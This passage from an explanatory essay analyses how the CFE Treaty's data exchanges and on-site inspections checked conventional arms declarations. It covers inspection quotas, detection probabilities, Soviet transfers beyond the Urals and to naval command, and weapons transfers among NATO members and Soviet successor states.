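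Koulik and Kokoski suggest that the number of weapons may have ruled out tagging. The final ceilings let the two alliances keep almost 158,000 weapons between them, and each weapon would have needed a tag. Tagging would also have been harder without production monitoring, because the factory is the natural place to do it. The treaty kept only a modest version, which let inspectors record serial numbers or put "special marks" on weapons about to be destroyed.

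In *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a study done at Argonne National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy, Houser (1990) assumed that both alliances wanted the least intrusive system possible, that they would not favour costly solutions, and that a long-term foreign presence was politically unacceptable. The treaty signed four months later fits these assumptions well. Fear of spying was probably part of the objection to permanent posts, since a foreign officer living beside a tank factory would learn much more than the number of tanks leaving it.

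Governments also doubted that they needed such measures to detect militarily significant cheating, because a build-up that large would involve many units and sites.

Koulik and Kokoski thought the treaty was an ideal place to test tags and wanted states to use the "special marks" to try out more advanced ones, though they conceded that this would add little to monitoring. Houser expected that a first treaty would not need tags and ground sensors because parity would come mainly from cutting Eastern forces. He argued that if a second treaty reduced both sides further, the smaller number of weapons would need closer tracking.

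### A missing handover

Arvenia, the invented state from the earlier example, has 840 tanks and a maximum of 850. Its neighbour Belmora has 300 tanks and a maximum of 320. During the year Arvenia brings 30 new tanks into service and decommissions 70 old ones. It scraps 20 of the old tanks and quietly gives the other 50 to Belmora. Belmora retires ten of its own tanks and puts the 50 in an undeclared barracks.

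| | Arvenia | Belmora |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening stock | 840 | 300 |
| Declared additions | 30 | 0 |
| Declared removals | 70 | 10 |
| Declared closing stock | 800 | 290 |
| Actual closing stock | 800 | 340 |
| National maximum | 850 | 320 |

Both declarations are internally consistent, but Belmora's puts it 30 tanks below its maximum when it is 20 above. An inspector who visits Belmora's declared units will find the declared number of tanks in each. Arvenia's figures are true, because 70 tanks did leave service and the annual exchange did not require it to report where they went. Later disputes over Armenia's and Azerbaijan's reports concerned gaps of this kind.

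Arvenia would run a greater risk if it tried to hide the handover in its own figures. If it declared only 20 removals and a closing stock of 850, it would have to assign 50 tanks it no longer had to particular units or depots, where inspectors could discover they were missing. Unit-level detail is therefore better at exposing a state that gives tanks away but claims to have kept them than one that receives tanks and hides them.

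If a rule had required Arvenia to name the recipient, its report of sending 50 tanks to Belmora would have contradicted Belmora's report of receiving none. The two governments could still have agreed to claim falsely, for instance, that Arvenia had scrapped all 70 tanks. To support that claim, Arvenia would have needed the remains of 50 more tanks than it had destroyed.

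## How did inspections test the declarations, and how likely were they to find an excess?

Each party could send teams to count the weapons at some of the places the others had declared. The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* provided for four kinds of inspection, and a host could refuse only one kind.

| Kind | What inspectors checked | Could the host refuse? | Limit on numbers | Minimum notice | Longest stay |
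| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared site | Weapons of a declared unit, store or airfield | No | Quota | 36 hours | 48 hours |
| Challenge | An area that nobody had declared | Yes | Part of the same quota | 36 hours | 24 hours |
| Reduction | Destruction or conversion of surplus weapons | No | None, except for finished conversions (ten visits a year) | 96 hours | As long as the announced work lasted |
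| Certification | Helicopters and training aircraft altered so that they no longer counted | No | None | 96 hours | Two days |

Inspectors came closest to complete knowledge during reduction inspections. A state announced its destruction work in periods of 30 to 90 days, and foreign inspectors could stay throughout or come and go. Afterwards they could check the remains for the serial numbers or special marks, and the host had to keep the remains for three days unless the inspectors finished sooner. At certification inspections they couldn't watch the aircraft being altered, but they could climb into the finished aircraft and have panels removed to check that the weapon wiring was gone.

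In both cases the owner had already offered the weapons for checking. The other parties relied on declared-site and challenge inspections to find weapons that a state had not declared.

### A visit to a declared site

The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* sets out the timetable of a visit. The invented 14th Tank Regiment can again serve as an example. Its government has declared 94 tanks, 40 infantry fighting vehicles and 18 howitzers, or 152 items in all.

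The inspecting state gives the host at least 36 hours' notice of when and where its team will enter the country, but does not say which site it will visit. The team has at most nine members, and the host has already had the chance to strike their names from a list. Escorts examine the team's equipment at the airport. The inspectors may bring binoculars, passive night-vision devices, cameras, dictaphones, tape measures, torches, compasses and laptops, and need permission for anything else.

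The team names the site between one and 16 hours after landing. The host may take up to six hours to prepare the regiment, and must get the team there within nine hours, or 15 if the site is in mountains.

At the barracks, the escorts give the team a diagram of the site. If several units share the site, the team has half an hour to choose one. The escorts then brief the team for up to an hour, stating how many weapons are present and explaining any difference from the last notified figures. If the notified figure was 152 and the regiment has 160 items that day, the escorts must say where the extra eight came from, when they arrived and how long they will stay. They must also say where any missing items are.

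If the difference exceeds 15 per cent of the declared holdings (23 items or more for this regiment), the inspectors may go next to the place the escorts have named, even if they could not normally reach it from their point of entry. A difference of eight does not give them this right, although the ordinary rules may still allow them to go there.

The team then has up to 48 hours to inspect the site on foot or by vehicle. At sites of 20 square kilometres or more, it can also ask for a helicopter for a total of one hour. The team may inspect the regiment's own ground and any shared areas. It can't inspect ground that belongs only to another unit without using up another inspection, but the escorts must still show it any of the regiment's weapons parked there.

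Before leaving, the inspectors write a report with the number of each type they saw, and the escorts countersign it and may add comments. If the two sides can't agree about something, the inspectors may measure it, photograph it with an instant camera, and attach the pictures and the host's explanation to the report. The report doesn't settle the disagreement, but the inspecting government can then raise it in the Joint Consultative Group.

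The regiment can have about ten hours' warning between the naming of the site and the start of the inspection, which is long enough to drive some tanks into a wood. However, the host doesn't know which site the team will name, so it would need a plan for moving the surplus at every site where it kept one. A satellite might also see the tanks while they were moving in the open.

### Sensitive points and narrow doors

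The escorts could declare any building, place or piece of equipment a "sensitive point" and refuse inspectors access to it. They could also cover individual items. Koulik and Kokoski cite an American official who said, shortly before the signing, that the United States wanted this right to protect its own facilities, perhaps communications and command centres.

Inspectors had no right to enter a building, or part of one, if it normally held none of the relevant weapons and could be entered only through doors no more than two metres wide. The negotiators chose that width because even the smallest tanks, armoured vehicles, aircraft, helicopters and assembled towed guns under the treaty are wider. Some mortars that counted as artillery would fit through, but the negotiators accepted this because the alternative was to let inspectors search every office and storeroom. A similar rule let escorts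 refuse to open a container with any dimension under two metres.

When the escorts denied access to something, they had to state whether it held any weapons covered by the treaty, and how many. If they said it held some, they had to display or declare them and "take steps to satisfy" the team that there were no more. That duty apparently did not apply if they said it held none. The inspectors could then record an ambiguity, and the escorts had to offer a "clarification", which the treaty does not define, but could still forbid photographs of a sensitive point. A host hiding ten tanks in a closed shed therefore had less to prove if it said the shed held none than if it admitted to five.

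Still, under the protocol, escorts had to keep sensitive points few and small, and a large shed would have drawn attention if the host repeatedly closed it to inspectors. Access could also be limited without hiding how much equipment was there. At concrete aircraft shelters, for example, inspectors needed permission to enter, but they could look inside, and escorts had to bring out any aircraft on request.

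### Challenge inspections

Some weapons were never at a declared site. The naval infantry's tanks, for example, counted towards the ceilings, but according to the American commentary, its units were not objects of verification. Other states could inspect them only through challenge inspections.

For a challenge inspection, the team outlined an area of up to 65 square kilometres on a map, with no two points more than 16 kilometres apart. A square of that size has sides of about eight kilometres. Days before the signing, negotiators still expected a limit of 100 square kilometres. According to Koulik and Kokoski, one concern was that an area that large in Germany could include several countries' facilities, so inspecting them would use up too much of Germany's quota.

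The inspecting state did not have to give a reason. The host had two hours to accept or refuse. If it accepted, it had the usual six hours to prepare and had to deliver the team within nine. Escorts could delay access to parts of the area, but if a delay lasted more than four hours, the team could cancel the inspection without it counting against the quota.

If the host refused a request, it had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no weapons subject to the limits. The request did not count against the quota, and the team could name another place.

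The text required every state with territory in the area to accept at least one challenge inspection a year. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* concludes that a state that consistently refused could be accused of bad faith. But a state with one secret depot could agree to every request except those that covered the depot. Its refusal would show the other states where to look, but not how many tanks were there.

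### The quotas

A state's passive quota, the number of inspections it had to accept, was a percentage of its declared objects of verification. Challenge inspections counted against the same quota, up to a fixed share of it. The table applies the percentages to the 1,507 objects that the six Eastern states declared in February 1991, as if that number had stayed the same, and rounds fractions down.

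| Period after entry into force | Quota, as a share of objects | Challenge inspections, at most, as a share of the quota | Inspections in the East | Left for declared sites if states used every challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline: first 120 days | 20% | 15% | 301 | 256 |
| Reductions: each of the next three years | 10% | 15% | 150 | 128 |
| Second validation: 120 days | 20% | 15% | 301 | 256 |
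| Every year afterwards | 15% | 23% | 226 | 175 |

The inspection quota was highest just after states declared their initial holdings and again when they claimed to have reached their ceilings. It was lowest during the reductions, when inspectors could also watch arms being destroyed, with no quota on those visits.

The formula for inspection quotas was one of the main disputes over verification in the negotiations. NATO wanted quotas based on a country's area and the number of treaty-limited weapons in it, while the Warsaw Pact wanted them based on the number of units, stores and training camps. Koulik and Kokoski cite independent estimates that NATO's formula would lead to about 800 inspections a year in the East and 350 in the West. Soviet officers calculated that NATO's plans for the baseline period (an average of five teams a day, each visiting two or three objects) would cover 1,200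 to 1,800 objects in the Soviet Union, which later declared only 910.

NATO replied that the Pact's formula would distort the quotas, because some states had many sites with few weapons and others had a few sites with large arsenals. Each side's argument favoured itself, since the East had more weapons and territory and NATO had more declared objects, as the February 1991 lists later showed.

The final formula was closer to the Pact's. The chief Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, had said that inspecting 7 or 8 per cent of objects would be enough, then offered 15 per cent for each validation period and 10 per cent a year otherwise. NATO obtained somewhat higher percentages but gave up its preferred basis for calculating the number of inspections. With 1,899 objects, it had to accept about 380 inspections in the baseline period, compared with 301 for the East. Because inspections were set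 as a percentage of objects, the unexpectedly low Soviet count also reduced the number of visits to Soviet forces.

Other rules stopped inspectors from concentrating on one target. If a quarter of the objects in Germany were American, American forces could receive no more than a quarter of the declared-site inspections there. No state could use more than half of another state's quota in a calendar year, a rule that mainly restricted the Soviet Union.

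Members of the same group could also inspect one another, up to five times a year for each pair, and these visits counted towards the inspected state's quota. Hungary had 58 objects, so its annual quota in the final period would have been eight. Two friendly neighbours could have used all eight and left NATO with none. The treaty forbade states from using these inspections to evade verification, but that purpose would have been hard to prove.

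### The chance of finding an excess

Suppose that a share f of the declared objects hold more weapons than their owners have declared, and that inspectors choose sites at random. One visit misses the violation with probability 1 − f. If the choices are independent, n visits all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that at least one visit finds an excess is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Koulik and Kokoski apply this to the baseline period, when NATO would have had 256 visits to declared objects in the East after using all its challenge inspections. If 10 per cent of the objects were in violation, the chance that 256 visits would find none of them is about two in a trillion, and even 29 visits would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 1 per cent were in violation, or about 15 objects, 256 visits would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one.

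Fewer visits make little difference in the 10 per cent case but matter a good deal in the 1 per cent case, where the chance of detection falls to 72 per cent for a year of the reduction period (128 visits) and 83 per cent for a year after the second validation (175 visits). Koulik and Kokoski suggest that states might leave part of their quota unused to save money and show trust. On these figures, doing so would lower the chance of finding violations confined to a few sites.

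They also argue that a large violation could not be confined to a few sites. If the East hid an extra 10 per cent of its permitted weapons at 1 per cent of its objects, each of those objects would have to hold about ten times its normal number. A typical Soviet object had about 80 limited items, so it would have to hold several hundred more vehicles, and satellites would surely detect them. Western experts at the time tended to put the threshold of military significance higher, at 20 to 30 per cent above the limits, which for tanks would mean at least 4,000 too many in one group. An excess that size would have to be spread over many sites, where random visits would soon find some of it.

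This is a good argument about a massive build-up at declared sites, but it depends on assumptions that don't all bias its conclusion in the same direction.

The formula allows inspectors to pick the same object twice. A coordinated group of states would avoid repeats, which helps slightly. If exactly 15 of the 1,507 objects are in violation and inspectors visit 256 different ones, the chance of missing them all is:

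(1,251/1,507) × (1,250/1,506) × … × (1,237/1,493) ≈ 0.060

There is one factor for each violating object, and the chance of detection rises from 92 to 94 per cent.

A more doubtful assumption is that an inspector who visits the right site always recognises the excess. Let d be the chance that he does. The formula becomes 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ, and for 256 visits it gives:

| Chance that an inspector at the site recognises the excess | 1% of objects in violation | 10% of objects in violation |
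| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 92% | over 99.99% |
| One in two | 72% | over 99.99% |
| One in four | 47% | 99.8% |
| One in ten | 23% | 92% |

An inspector might miss a surplus because it is behind a closed door, or because it was moved out after the inspection was announced. He might also count eight tanks too many and be told that they belong to the next regiment and will return there on Friday. That could be true, and to refute it he would have to show that the next regiment isn't eight tanks short. The formula gives the chance of seeing a discrepancy, but governments may then need several more visits to establish what the discrepancy means.

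Even the adjusted formula assumes that inspectors miss things by chance, independently at each site. If a state has a concealment method that works at every base, d is zero everywhere and more visits do not help.

Koulik and Kokoski's figures also treat the East as a single target. Hungary's baseline quota was 11 inspections. If one of its 58 objects was in violation, 11 visits to different objects had a 19 per cent chance of including it. If six were in violation, about a tenth of the total, the chance of visiting at least one was 73 per cent. If a tenth of the objects across the whole East were in violation, detection was practically certain. A former Pact member that distrusted its neighbour could make only five inspections there a year. Its chance of finding a violation was 41 per cent if a tenth of the neighbour's objects were in violation, and 5 per cent if one in a hundred was.

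The chance of finding an excess rises somewhat with repeated inspections. In the final period, inspectors can visit up to 15 per cent of a state's objects each year. If they choose afresh each year and use the whole quota on declared objects, they have a 56 per cent chance of reaching a single violating object within five years, provided that the surplus stays where it is.

The greatest limitation is that inspections of declared sites cannot find weapons kept only at undeclared ones. The share of declared objects in violation is then zero, so the probability of finding a violation, 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ, is zero for any number of visits. The 50 unreported tanks that the invented state of Belmora put in an undeclared barracks are an example. Random challenge inspections would not solve this, because the 45 available in the East during the baseline period could cover only about 2,900 square kilometres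 of an area of application of more than six million. To find the barracks, the inspecting state would need to know roughly where it was before requesting an inspection, and Belmora would have to let the team in.

### Random or intelligence-led?

Inspectors could pick sites at random or go where intelligence pointed. Koulik and Kokoski call the latter "cued" sampling and recommend using both.

Good intelligence can greatly reduce the number of visits needed to find an excess. Suppose that satellite analysts list suspicious sites and that one in three has an excess. Ten visits to listed sites then have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If 1 per cent of all objects are in violation, that is a better chance than 256 random visits would have, but ten visits using a list no better than chance would find a violation only about 10 per cent of the time.

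A state that knows what satellites can see can hide weapons where they can't see them, and the list will then contain the wrong sites. Random visits avoid this weakness because the state can't work out which declared sites will escape inspection. They also test the intelligence. If inspectors keep finding surpluses at sites that analysts had considered clean, the analysts need to change their methods.

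Most parties had little intelligence of their own and depended on what the United States and the Soviet Union chose to share, on listening posts, and on commercial images too coarse to show a tank. France planned to use satellites to identify sites, aircraft to look more closely once the treaty allowed overflights, and inspectors to check disputed cases.

The formula also assumes that inspections are coordinated, since sixteen governments choosing sites separately might visit the same convenient bases. NATO set up a Verification Coordinating Committee to standardise inspections, but many members were reluctant to submit detailed plans, reportedly for security reasons. An American proposal for a joint verification staff had already failed, mainly because several allies expected the United States to dominate it. Early in 1991, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland pressed for all parties to share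 inspection results. The Western governments responded cautiously and offered to cooperate only case by case.

### What the inspection record proves

Simonet's totals for the treaty's first twenty years, more than 5,500 inspections and more than 72,000 items eliminated, are evidence of two different things.

The eliminations are the stronger evidence because inspectors were free to watch them, so a state could hardly have faked them on a large scale. They show that a great many weapons were destroyed, but not how many remained, because a state could destroy every tank it listed as surplus and still have others it never declared.

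States that had recently been enemies opened their bases to one another for years, which few people would have predicted in 1980. But the total of 5,500 visits doesn't show how likely inspectors were to find an excess, which depends on how they chose the sites and what they found. The protocol barred anyone from publishing an inspection's findings without the inspecting state's consent, and the Joint Consultative Group met in private, so outsiders cannot work out a rate of discrepancies from the total. The formula also cannot use 5,500 as n, because a visit in 1993 could not detect tanks that arrived in 1999, and after Russia suspended its participation in 2007 the continuing inspections tested only the other parties.

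If 16 of the East's 1,507 objects had been in violation, 256 faultless random visits to different objects would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of missing all 16. The record is therefore good evidence against widespread false declarations at the inspected sites, but weak evidence about undeclared sites.

### The Vienna Document and Open Skies

Two other arrangements, both outside the CFE Treaty, provided further information. The Vienna Document, which 34 states adopted in November 1990, set no ceilings. Its members agreed to exchange annual data on their forces, budgets and plans for deploying major weapons, to announce certain military activities in advance, and to consult about unusual ones. It also had its own compliance checks. Neutral countries such as Sweden took part, so it covered forces that the CFE Treaty did not. The advance calendar of exercises could also help a CFE inspector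 judge whether a missing battalion was really away on training. The current version dates from 2011 and remains formally in effect, but Russia no longer supplies its annual data.

Aerial inspection was the main tool that the CFE negotiators had left for later. NATO's deputy secretary general called its absence "one of the significant omissions" from the treaty. Aerial inspection mattered most to the 20 signatories without advanced spy satellites, because an aircraft could fly low enough to photograph individual vehicles and could circle over one place. The Soviet Union wanted simpler sensors and pictures that everyone could see, while NATO wanted better sensors and less sharing. Koulik and Kokoski thought that NATO should perhaps have accepted the Soviet terms at first and improved the sensors later.

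A separate agreement, the Treaty on Open Skies, filled part of the gap. Signed in March 1992 and in force since 2002, it allows unarmed observation flights over a member's whole territory, including places that a CFE host could have closed to a challenge inspection, and makes the images available to all members. A flight can reveal vehicles parked outside an undeclared barracks, but not those inside. The United States left the treaty in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, so the remaining members can no longer fly over either country.

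## How did the Soviet Union take weapons out of the count without destroying them?

How many weapons a state had to eliminate and how many inspections it had to accept depended on what it declared when it signed the treaty. By November 1990, before any inspectors arrived, the Soviet Union had lowered both numbers by moving weapons out of the area the treaty covered, placing others under naval command, and listing far fewer sites than NATO expected.

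### Weapons sent beyond the Urals

The treaty applied only as far east as the Ural Mountains, and its formula for reductions did not count weapons that had left the area before signature. Koulik and Kokoski estimate that the Soviet Union moved about 17,000 tanks east of the Urals before then. The Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), delivered to the Joint Consultative Group, gives slightly lower figures for the period from January 1989. The table uses these lower figures to estimate what the Soviet Union would have had to eliminate if the weapons had stayed.

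| Category | Actual reduction liability | Moved east | Liability if they had stayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battle tanks | 7,575 | 16,400 | 23,975 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 9,890 | 15,900 | 25,790 |
| Artillery | 763 | 25,000 | 25,763 |
| Total | 18,228 | 57,300 | 75,528 |

On these figures, the move removed about three quarters of the total liability and nearly all of the liability for artillery. The last column is an upper estimate, because Moscow would have exported or scrapped some of the weapons anyway, and might not have accepted the same ceilings if it had needed to destroy so many weapons to meet them.

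The Soviet Union said it moved the equipment because its army was leaving Eastern Europe, carrying out cuts that Mikhail Gorbachev had announced in 1988, and adopting a defensive doctrine. About 8,000 of the tanks went to units in the eastern Soviet Union and the other 8,400 went into storage. The explanation is partly plausible, since equipment leaving Germany and Hungary had to be put somewhere, but it doesn't account for why so much of it had to cross the Urals. Avoiding the cost of destroying it was an obvious motive.

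Moscow had not kept the operation secret. The chief of the Soviet General Staff described many of the movements at a Pentagon press conference in early October 1990, according to *From Treaty Signature to Ratification*, a chapter in the American inspection agency's history of the treaty. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze sent US Secretary of State James Baker a detailed list on 13 October.

After the data exchange, American officials told President Bush that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low, including 6,000 to 11,000 tanks. Koulik and Kokoski report that some officials suspected a deliberate misstatement, meant to let trains keep moving equipment east of the Urals after the signing. Others thought that commanders had missed the deadline and falsified their reports, or that the army had intended to reach the declared levels but managed the move badly. Any of these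 would have violated the treaty, because tanks still west of the Urals on 19 November had to be counted.

The American estimates were older than officials had first said, so they probably included tanks that left shortly afterwards. In January 1991 American intelligence reduced its estimate of the gap to 2,000–3,000 items, or 3 to 4 per cent of what the Soviet Union had declared. That gap is too small to support the theory of large-scale falsification, though it doesn't rule out that some trains left late.

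The relocation broke no rule. Douglas Hogg, a British foreign office minister, conceded in a written answer in Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament, that it was "not illegal under the treaty", but he was concerned that it created a potentially threatening stockpile just outside the area. The United States had also used the gap, on a smaller scale, by transferring to Egypt and several other countries about 14 per cent of its tank holdings, which it would otherwise have had to destroy in Europe.

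The move served one of the treaty's aims, preventing a surprise attack, because a tank in Siberia is a long way from Germany. American satellites found many of the weapons rusting in the open, and the Los Angeles Times' *22 Nations Sign Pact to Slash Europe Arsenals* (1990) reported a Pentagon view that the Soviet Union would need two years to rebuild a threatening force from them. But the treaty was also meant to make the reductions hard to reverse, and the move worked against that because stored tanks, unlike scrapped ones, could be brought back.

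### A promise kept late

In June 1991 the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. These 14,500 items were about a quarter of the weapons it had moved there. It also promised not to build a strategic reserve from the moved weapons or store them in sets that could equip whole units. The promises were political, not legally binding, and gave other states no right to inspect. Moscow only had to leave "sufficient visible evidence" of destruction, which in practice meant evidence that satellites could see.

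Russia inherited the promise but was slow to carry it out. *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, from the same American history, says that little was done in 1992–93 and that the work went slowly afterwards. Six weeks before the deadline, General Dmitri Kharchenko told the Joint Consultative Group that Russia could not afford to finish on time. He asked for three more years and argued that the weather had already made the weapons useless.

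At a review conference in May 1996, the other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000 and a different kind of proof for tanks and armoured vehicles that had been left outdoors. Russia would display these with their hatches and engine covers open, and foreign experts could examine them at their own expense before the vehicles were scrapped.

By the next review conference, in 2001, Russia had eliminated 14,500 weapons but still had 2,300 tanks to destroy, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. Presumably other types of weapon had made up the total. The association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* records that Russia announced it had finished destroying the tanks in June 2003, and that the United States and its allies confirmed this. Russia kept the promise in full, but seven and a half years late. The promise set no number or deadline for destroying the other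 42,800 or so weapons.

### Divisions that joined the navy

NATO objected much more strongly when Moscow did not count weapons that had stayed west of the Urals. The Soviet army had transferred three motorised rifle divisions to the navy as coastal defence units. The Soviet Union argued that the treaty did not limit the equipment of these divisions or of several other forces.

General Omelichev, first deputy chief of the General Staff, defended the transfer in the army newspaper in February 1991. He said it had begun in 1987, in response to NATO's superiority in amphibious forces, and that the Vienna talks had never covered naval forces. The mandate for the talks did cover only ground, air and air defence forces, and the West had insisted on leaving navies out. Some American officials told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the General Staff was using the dispute to press for naval arms control.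 The Pentagon tended to see the transfer as "plain old chiseling".

The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet argument. Under Article III of the treaty, weapons counted regardless of which organisation held them, and none of the exemptions covered tanks under naval command. The parties had made a separate declaration on land-based naval aircraft, which suggests that they would have excluded naval tanks explicitly if they had meant to. The Soviet reading would also have made the ceilings meaningless, because any state with a coast could have reduced its count by putting a division under naval command.

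According to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the first Soviet declaration left out more than 6,000 items held by the navy and other organisations. In February 1991 Moscow agreed to count the equipment of DOSAAF, a paramilitary training body, and the tanks and artillery of its internal security forces. That left 5,457 items in dispute:

| Force | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Outcome in June 1991 |
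| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | Navy keeps them; equal cuts elsewhere |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | Navy keeps them; equal cuts elsewhere |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | Exempt as security equipment, but capped |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 | Counted |
| Total | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 | |

Baker refused to recommend the treaty to the Senate until the two sides had settled the dispute, which also delayed the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. He and the Soviet foreign minister reached a settlement in Lisbon on 1 June 1991, and all 22 signatories accepted it in Vienna two weeks later.

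The legally binding *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) let the navy keep its equipment but required the Soviet Union to offset it. The Soviet Union would eliminate a further 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces so that its total holdings, including the navy's, would stay within every ceiling. Of the armoured combat vehicles, 753 were MT-LBs that it only had to convert into look-alikes, which did not count toward the ceilings.

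The Soviet Union had to destroy half of the weapons inside the area. For the 933 tanks, its negotiators agreed to round this up to 467. It could move the other half out of the area if it destroyed an equal number of weapons outside it. These did not have to be the same weapons, so it could send a modern tank east and scrap an old one there, where foreign inspectors had no right to watch.

Neither side formally gave up its interpretation of Article III, but Moscow conceded the point in substance. The drafters described the equipment as "in the Treaty-limited categories" to avoid saying whether the treaty limited it. Under another clause, however, all such equipment based on land in the area counts "irrespective of assignment" unless a document specifically exempts it.

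The transfer of the divisions was lawful, but leaving their weapons out of the totals broke the treaty. The ceilings were not yet binding in November 1990, but the duty to exchange data was. *Inspections and Verification*, part of a US Senate committee's report on the treaty, explains that the signatories had agreed to apply this duty from signature. The 933 tanks involved were about 7 per cent of the Soviet maximum, so the direct military effect was modest, but the principle that transferred weapons did not count would have defeated the treaty's purpose.

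### Why the navy's tanks counted but were hard to inspect

The transfer kept one advantage after the settlement, because naval infantry remained open only to challenge inspection. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains that a fighting unit was normally an object of verification only if it belonged to the land, air or air defence forces. Negotiators had agreed during the talks that naval infantry would not qualify.

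The settlement treated the coastal defence units in the same way. Their weapons counted, and Moscow had to report them in the same detail as the army's, but other states could inspect them only through challenge inspections. Soviet negotiators accepted that systematic refusals would break their promise of effective verification, but reserved the right to refuse in exceptional cases. When a regiment moved from the army to the navy, its weapons therefore still counted, but the host state was no longer obliged to admit inspectors to its site.

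### The Black Sea Fleet

The settlement assumed a single Soviet state that could cut its army to make room for its navy. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia and Ukraine both claimed the Black Sea Fleet, which was based in Crimea, on Ukrainian territory, and had mainly Russian crews and officers. *Accounting for TLE Among the Successor States*, another chapter of the American history, lists the weapons with its land units in 1995:

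| Unit | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coastal defence division | 175 | 450 | 72 |
| Naval infantry brigade | 50 | 218 | 45 |
| Total | 225 | 668 | 117 |

The two presidents agreed in June 1993 to split the fleet roughly in half, but the agreement collapsed almost at once. Later attempts in 1993, 1994 and 1996 also failed. Neither country made the reductions due for these units. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine, Complying with CFE, Seeks Withdrawal of Russian Ground Forces* reports that Ukraine had met all its other reduction quotas by the November 1995 deadline, and that its officials said they could not eliminate the hardware of what they called Russia's division and brigade. Both countries were still out of compliance in the spring of 1996.

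The parties knew which units held these thousand or so weapons, and nobody was hiding them. The 1991 statement had not provided for two states inheriting the obligation and disagreeing about who owned the equipment.

### Fewer sites to visit

NATO expected about 1,600 Soviet objects of verification, partly because the chief Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, had told other diplomats informally in early October 1990 that there would be 1,600 at signature and about 1,500 after the reductions. Some American calculations went above 1,900. The Soviet list had 895, later corrected to 910. The table shows how many inspections the quotas would have produced from each figure, with fractions rounded down, if the number of objects had stayed the same.

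| Period | From 1,600 objects | From 895 | From 910 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 120 days | 320 | 179 | 182 |
| Three years of reductions | 480 | 267 | 273 |
| Second validation, 120 days | 320 | 179 | 182 |
| Total over these 44 months | 1,120 | 625 | 637 |
| Each later year | 240 | 134 | 136 |

With the corrected list, other states lost 483 inspections over the first 44 months, or 43 per cent of what they had expected, and about 100 a year after that.

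This overstates the loss of coverage. Because the quota is a percentage, inspectors can visit one object in five during the first 120 days whether the list has 1,600 entries or 910. If a site was removed because its weapons were gone, inspectors simply had one less place to check. Coverage was lost when sites were removed for the other reasons Soviet officials gave, which included merging weak units and emptying support units of weapons limited by the treaty.

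Merging sites makes each inspection harder. Western experts thought the Soviet Union had counted each large base as one site where NATO would have counted several, and NATO officials complained that a team could not cover neighbouring sites properly in 48 hours. Soviet officials presented part of the merging as a benefit to inspectors. The Soviet Union had turned some understrength divisions into storage sites, and the officials said a team could now inspect many of these as a single object.

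The 360 chemical, communications and control units had apparently given up all their treaty-limited equipment. If one of them had secretly kept ten armoured carriers, inspectors could now have reached it only through a challenge inspection.

NATO governments never established that the new list was false. The American revision of January 1991 concerned the number of weapons, not sites, and neither of the Soviet statements of June 1991 mentions the site count. The protocol left much of the grouping of units to the state that owned them, so if the Soviet explanations were true, the shorter list complied with the protocol. The shorter list still weakened verification, mainly where several units now shared one inspection. Grinevsky had given a figure of 1,600 only weeks earlier, which made it harder for other governments to accept the explanations on trust.

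## What happened when weapons changed hands and the change was not reported?

The Soviet Union had moved weapons within a single state. After it broke up at the end of 1991, weapons passed between governments, and the supplier's records often did not match the recipient's. NATO members also transferred thousands of weapons to one another in those years, but they published the figures.

### Transfers that both sides announced

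NATO's plan to pass modern tanks to allies that would scrap older ones shrank from more than 2,700 tanks as it took shape. The Federation of American Scientists' account of the reductions puts the initial detailed plan at 2,578 tanks and the final number at 2,450:

| Recipient | From the United States | From Germany | From the Netherlands | Total tanks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turkey | 932 | 85 | 0 | 1,017 |
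| Greece | 671 | 0 | 169 | 840 |
| Spain | 311 | 0 | 0 | 311 |
| Denmark | 0 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Norway | 0 | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| Portugal | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 1,994 | 287 | 169 | 2,450 |

The donors also gave away 1,274 armoured combat vehicles and 482 artillery pieces. The recipients took over the corresponding duty to eliminate weapons, so the alliance's total still fell as planned. The United States avoided the cost of cutting up tanks that Turkey could use. It destroyed only 639 of its own tanks, all old M-47s.

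Because the figures list both parties, an outsider can compare one account with another. According to Hansard (1993), a British minister told the House of Lords in October 1993 that Greece had so far received 843 tanks and 255 artillery pieces. The American table gives Greece 840 tanks and the same number of artillery pieces. For Turkey, the minister's figure of 550 armoured combat vehicles is 16 higher than the total in the American table, although the American table is later. Small gaps like these may come from late changes of plan or from counting rules, and anyone trying to resolve them would know which governments to ask.

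### Dividing the Soviet arsenal

Russia at first wanted to be the only successor to the Soviet Union under the CFE Treaty. Bailes, Hagelin and colleagues (2003) report in *Armament and Disarmament in the Caucasus and Central Asia* that participants in a meeting at NATO headquarters in January 1992 decided instead that every new state in the treaty's area should join. On 15 May 1992, eight former Soviet republics met in Tashkent and divided the Soviet ceilings among themselves.

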